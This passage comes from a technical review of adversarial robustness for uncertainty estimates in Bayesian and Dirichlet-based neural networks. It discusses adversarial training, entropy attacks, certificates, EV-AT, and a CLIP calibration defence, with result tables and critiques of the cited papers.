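All the networks in these tests have one fixed set of weights, so they have no weight samples that could disagree. Their model uncertainty is therefore zero by definition, and all of their entropy is data uncertainty. This means the results don't show whether adversarial training protects the disagreement among a BNN's samples. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that nearly all downloadable robust networks are deterministic. They plan to test BNNs with adversarial training and cite Carbone and colleagues as a starting point, although that paper argued that BNNs were robust without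 it.

Training a BNN against wrong labels may not protect its uncertainty estimates. Feng and colleagues review earlier attempts to train BNNs on attacked inputs, beginning with Adv-BNN, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2018. A year later, Zimmermann found that Adv-BNN's robustness fell significantly when the attacker used gradients averaged over weight samples. In 2022, Doan and colleagues observed that training on attacked inputs might make the posterior collapse, and added a term to the objective to prevent it. A collapsed posterior could still give robust labels, but its weight samples would nearly always agree, even on unfamiliar inputs, so disagreement among them could no longer be used to detect such inputs.

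### Is the result still a posterior?

Feng and colleagues also object to adversarial training in principle. Variational inference relies on an identity which ensures that maximising its objective on the training data brings the approximate distribution as close as possible to the true posterior. Adversarial training replaces the training inputs with attacked ones that change as the weights change. The identity then no longer holds for the original model, and the spread of the weights no longer estimates the uncertainty that remains given the original data. Feng and colleagues call for a principled way to defend Bayesian methods.

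*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* offers one. It changes the model as well as the training. In the new model, someone may tamper with each input $x$ and turn it into $x'$, and the label depends on $x'$. The probability of a label is then an average over possible attacks:

$$p(y \mid x, w) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \mid x, w}\big[p(y \mid x', w)\big]$$

Bayes' rule with this likelihood gives what the paper calls the robust posterior. On this view, adversarial training of a BNN does approximate a posterior, but for a model that accounts for attacks. The resulting uncertainty has a different meaning from that of the original posterior, and may be more useful for a system under attack.

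This answer works only if the attack doesn't depend on the true label. Ordinary adversarial training uses the label, and the paper derives it as a special case by choosing the worst attack for each label. The resulting "probabilities" don't add up to 1, so they can't be the likelihood of any model of how labels arise. In the two-class example, the attacked network gives label A a probability of 0.54 when A is correct and label B a probability of 0.06 when B is correct, which total 0.60. An attack on the class that the network predicts would avoid the problem, since it depends only on $x$ and $w$. For attacks that use the label, Feng and colleagues' objection still applies, though training may still produce a useful distribution over weights.

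The training method introduces another approximation by maximising the average of the log probabilities instead of the log of the average, which is harder to optimise. If two equally likely attacks leave the correct label with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the log of the average is −0.69 and the average of the logs is −1.20. Averaging the logs gives the damaging attack more weight than it has in the model.

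The paper proves that the two steps of Bayesian Adversarial Learning, a rival method that Ye and Zhu proposed in 2018, can't both come from a single probability distribution.

### Adversarially trained BNNs under entropy attacks

The experiments used small convolutional BNNs, trained on MNIST with mean-field inference. The defended versions differ in the attacks used to train them. "Ordinary" training adds one-step attacks to each batch. "Noisy" training adds random noise to those attacks, "mixed" training uses several kinds of attack, including PGD+, and "learned" training uses attacks generated by a second network. The table shows accuracy in per cent and the negative log-likelihood (NLL), for which lower is better. The entropy attack is designed to raise the entropy of the predictions. All attacks had a budget of 2 in the $\ell_2$ norm.

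| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD+ | Entropy attack | Clean NLL | NLL, entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96 | 6 | 53 | 89 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary | 87 | 14 | 60 | 79 | 2.82 | 3.24 |
| Noisy | 96 | 67 | 84 | 93 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Learned | 96 | 60 | 83 | 93 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Mixed | 97 | 70 | 87 | 94 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Under the entropy attack, the BNN with ordinary adversarial training did worse than the one with no defence. Most of that gap existed before the attack, which lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 8 points and the undefended network's by 7. The training seems to have made the network worse in general, rather than more vulnerable to this attack in particular. The training was also weak, since the network kept only 14% accuracy against 50-step PGD. A BNN trained on many-step attacks might give quite different results.

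The better defences kept more labels correct under the entropy attack, but none had a lower NLL than the undefended network. Neither column measures entropy, so we can't tell from the table whether the attack achieved its aim.

Another experiment in the paper tests this more directly, using equal numbers of digits and FashionMNIST clothing images. The attacks on the digits aimed to change their predicted labels and raise their entropy, while the attacks on the clothing aimed to lower its entropy. The system then kept the half of the images with the lowest entropy. Mixed and learned training gave the highest accuracy on the kept images at every attack strength. This is direct evidence that training on attacked inputs can improve a BNN's uncertainty estimates as well as its labels. However, the paper reports the result only as a graph, for one small network and for total uncertainty. Mixed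 training had also included PGD+ attacks, though learned training had not.

Ordinary adversarial training looked better in regression. On wine quality, the entropy attack raised the typical error from 0.75 to 15.6 for the undefended BNN, from 0.76 to 6.7 with ordinary training, and from 0.74 to 1.1 with mixed training. Learned training had the smallest error under attack, at 0.89. An error of 15.6 is larger than the whole range of quality scores, so this attack budget allows far more than a subtle change.

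The framework's other defence tries to work out what each new input looked like before any attack, without changing how the network is trained. It averages the predictions for all the training images, giving more weight to those from which an attacker could plausibly have produced the input. One version kept 81% accuracy under PGD, the best result in the study. But the averaging blurs the predictions, and that version's NLL on clean digits was 3.46, nearly thirty times that of the undefended network. The defence also needs the whole training set available when it makes predictions.

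### Certificates

Every result so far depends on how strong the attack was. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget can cause a certain kind of failure, so a stronger attack can't overturn it. The usual certificate for a classifier guarantees the label, which constrains uncertainty very little. With ten classes, a prediction's entropy can range from zero to nearly the maximum while its label stays the same. Given a picture of a shoe, a digit classifier might be certified to answer "7" under every small perturbation, whether or not it is confident.

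Some certificates also bound the probability of the correct class. Suppose a two-class network has a certificate that this probability stays above 0.8. Its entropy then can't exceed 0.50 nats, which limits under-confidence attacks, but an over-confidence attack can still push the entropy to zero. Stopping that attack also requires an upper bound on the probability. If the probability must stay between 0.6 and 0.8, the entropy must stay between 0.50 and 0.67 nats. These bounds still don't determine the model uncertainty, because the same average prediction can come from samples that agree or disagree. A certificate for model uncertainty would also have to cover the individual samples.

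In 2021, Wicker and colleagues proposed a way to train BNNs for certifiable robustness. Feng and colleagues call the idea clever, but object that it changes the variational objective and so, like adversarial training, is no longer Bayesian inference. They also found the double softmax and the weaker order of averaging in the code for its attacks. They report that correcting these errors lowers the robust accuracy of an HMC network on FashionMNIST from 40% to around 6% at a budget of 0.1. The errors affect the results of attacks, so they don't invalidate any proof, but they suggest that the gap between the networks' certified and actual robustness is smaller than it seemed. Feng and colleagues add that certificates in general hold only for perturbations much smaller than the standard budgets.

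Some methods guarantee bounds on uncertainty for networks other than BNNs. Median smoothing bounds an uncertainty estimate directly, but for Dirichlet networks the detection score it guaranteed was close to the worst possible. Another method bounds the calibration error, which doesn't determine the order in which inputs are rejected.

### Training on the uncertainty itself

Two recent defences for non-Bayesian networks put uncertainty into the training objective. Both use a Dirichlet distribution, so the network outputs a total amount of evidence as well as class probabilities.

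Sournac and colleagues call their method Evidential Adversarial Training (EV-AT). During training, PGD searches for the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters, and the network learns to keep that change small. They prove that if no logarithm changes by more than $\rho$, no class probability changes by more than a factor of $e^{2\rho}$. For $\rho = 0.1$, a probability of 0.90 could fall no lower than 0.74. Training encourages a small $\rho$ but doesn't guarantee one.

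They tested EV-AT on CIFAR-10 against six other kinds of adversarial training, using AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. Their main measure is the AUGRC, the average share of all inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong across all rejection rates, so lower is better. Averaged over clean and attacked images and four ways of augmenting the training data, EV-AT scored 6.52% and TRADES-AWP, the best-balanced of the other methods, scored 7.68%. Accuracy was 71.8% with EV-AT and 70.3% with TRADES-AWP.

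The AUGRC depends on the number of errors as well as on how well uncertainty picks them out. For an error rate $e$,

$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{e^2}{2} + e(1-e)(1-\text{AUROC})$$

where the AUROC is the probability that a random error is more uncertain than a random correct answer. Solving for the AUROC separates the two effects. The table does this for attacked images and the most basic augmentation.

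| Training | Accuracy under attack | AUGRC | AUGRC with perfect ranking | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 51.6% | 12.3% | 11.7% | 0.975 |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.9% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 0.939 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 11.3% | 9.6% | 0.932 |
| EV-AT | 55.4% | 10.7% | 10.0% | 0.970 |

EV-AT ranked errors clearly better than the two methods with similar accuracy, but no better than ordinary adversarial training, which made more errors. The comparison also bears on the argument of Ledda and colleagues, because improving robust accuracy did not also improve the uncertainty estimates. Newer training methods raised robust accuracy by more than four points but made the ranking worse.

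Part of EV-AT's advantage comes from adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the weights during training. Without it, and with a different augmentation, EV-AT's average AUGRC was 8.21%, slightly worse than the 7.93% of ordinary adversarial training.

The implied AUROCs are very high for a network under attack, and they don't fit Sournac and colleagues' description of uncertainty as no longer separating right answers from wrong ones. Much of this is because AutoAttack tries only to change the label, and its usual implementation returns the original image when it fails, so correct answers keep their normal confidence. An attack such as PGD+ would be a harder test.

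In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions and can therefore sort images into classes it never trained on. They found that attacks meant to change CLIP's predicted labels often lowered its uncertainty too, even with a budget of 1/255. Their defence treats CLIP's similarity scores as Dirichlet parameters and trains the model to give an attacked image the same distribution as the original.

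The table shows average accuracy over 16 datasets, with AutoAttack at a budget of 1/255. TeCoA and TGA-ZSR are earlier forms of adversarial training for CLIP.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no defence | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| TeCoA | 43.8% | 28.7% |
| TGA-ZSR | 49.9% | 30.5% |
| Lu and colleagues | 54.2% | 30.6% |

The gain over TGA-ZSR is almost entirely on clean images. On satellite images the defence did much worse than TeCoA, at 2.3% against 11.4%. Lu and colleagues think this is because CLIP's original predictions are poor there, which leaves little worth preserving.

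They report in a graph a lower calibration error than the earlier defences under AutoAttack at 2/255, and better detection of errors. The amount of evidence has no natural meaning in this model. A similarity of 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1 becomes a Dirichlet parameter of about 57 million, so the formula for model uncertainty gives almost zero for every image. Only the order of the values can be informative. As with EV-AT, the main attacks try to change the predicted label. The stabilizing attack would directly test whether the new training protects the uncertainty estimates.
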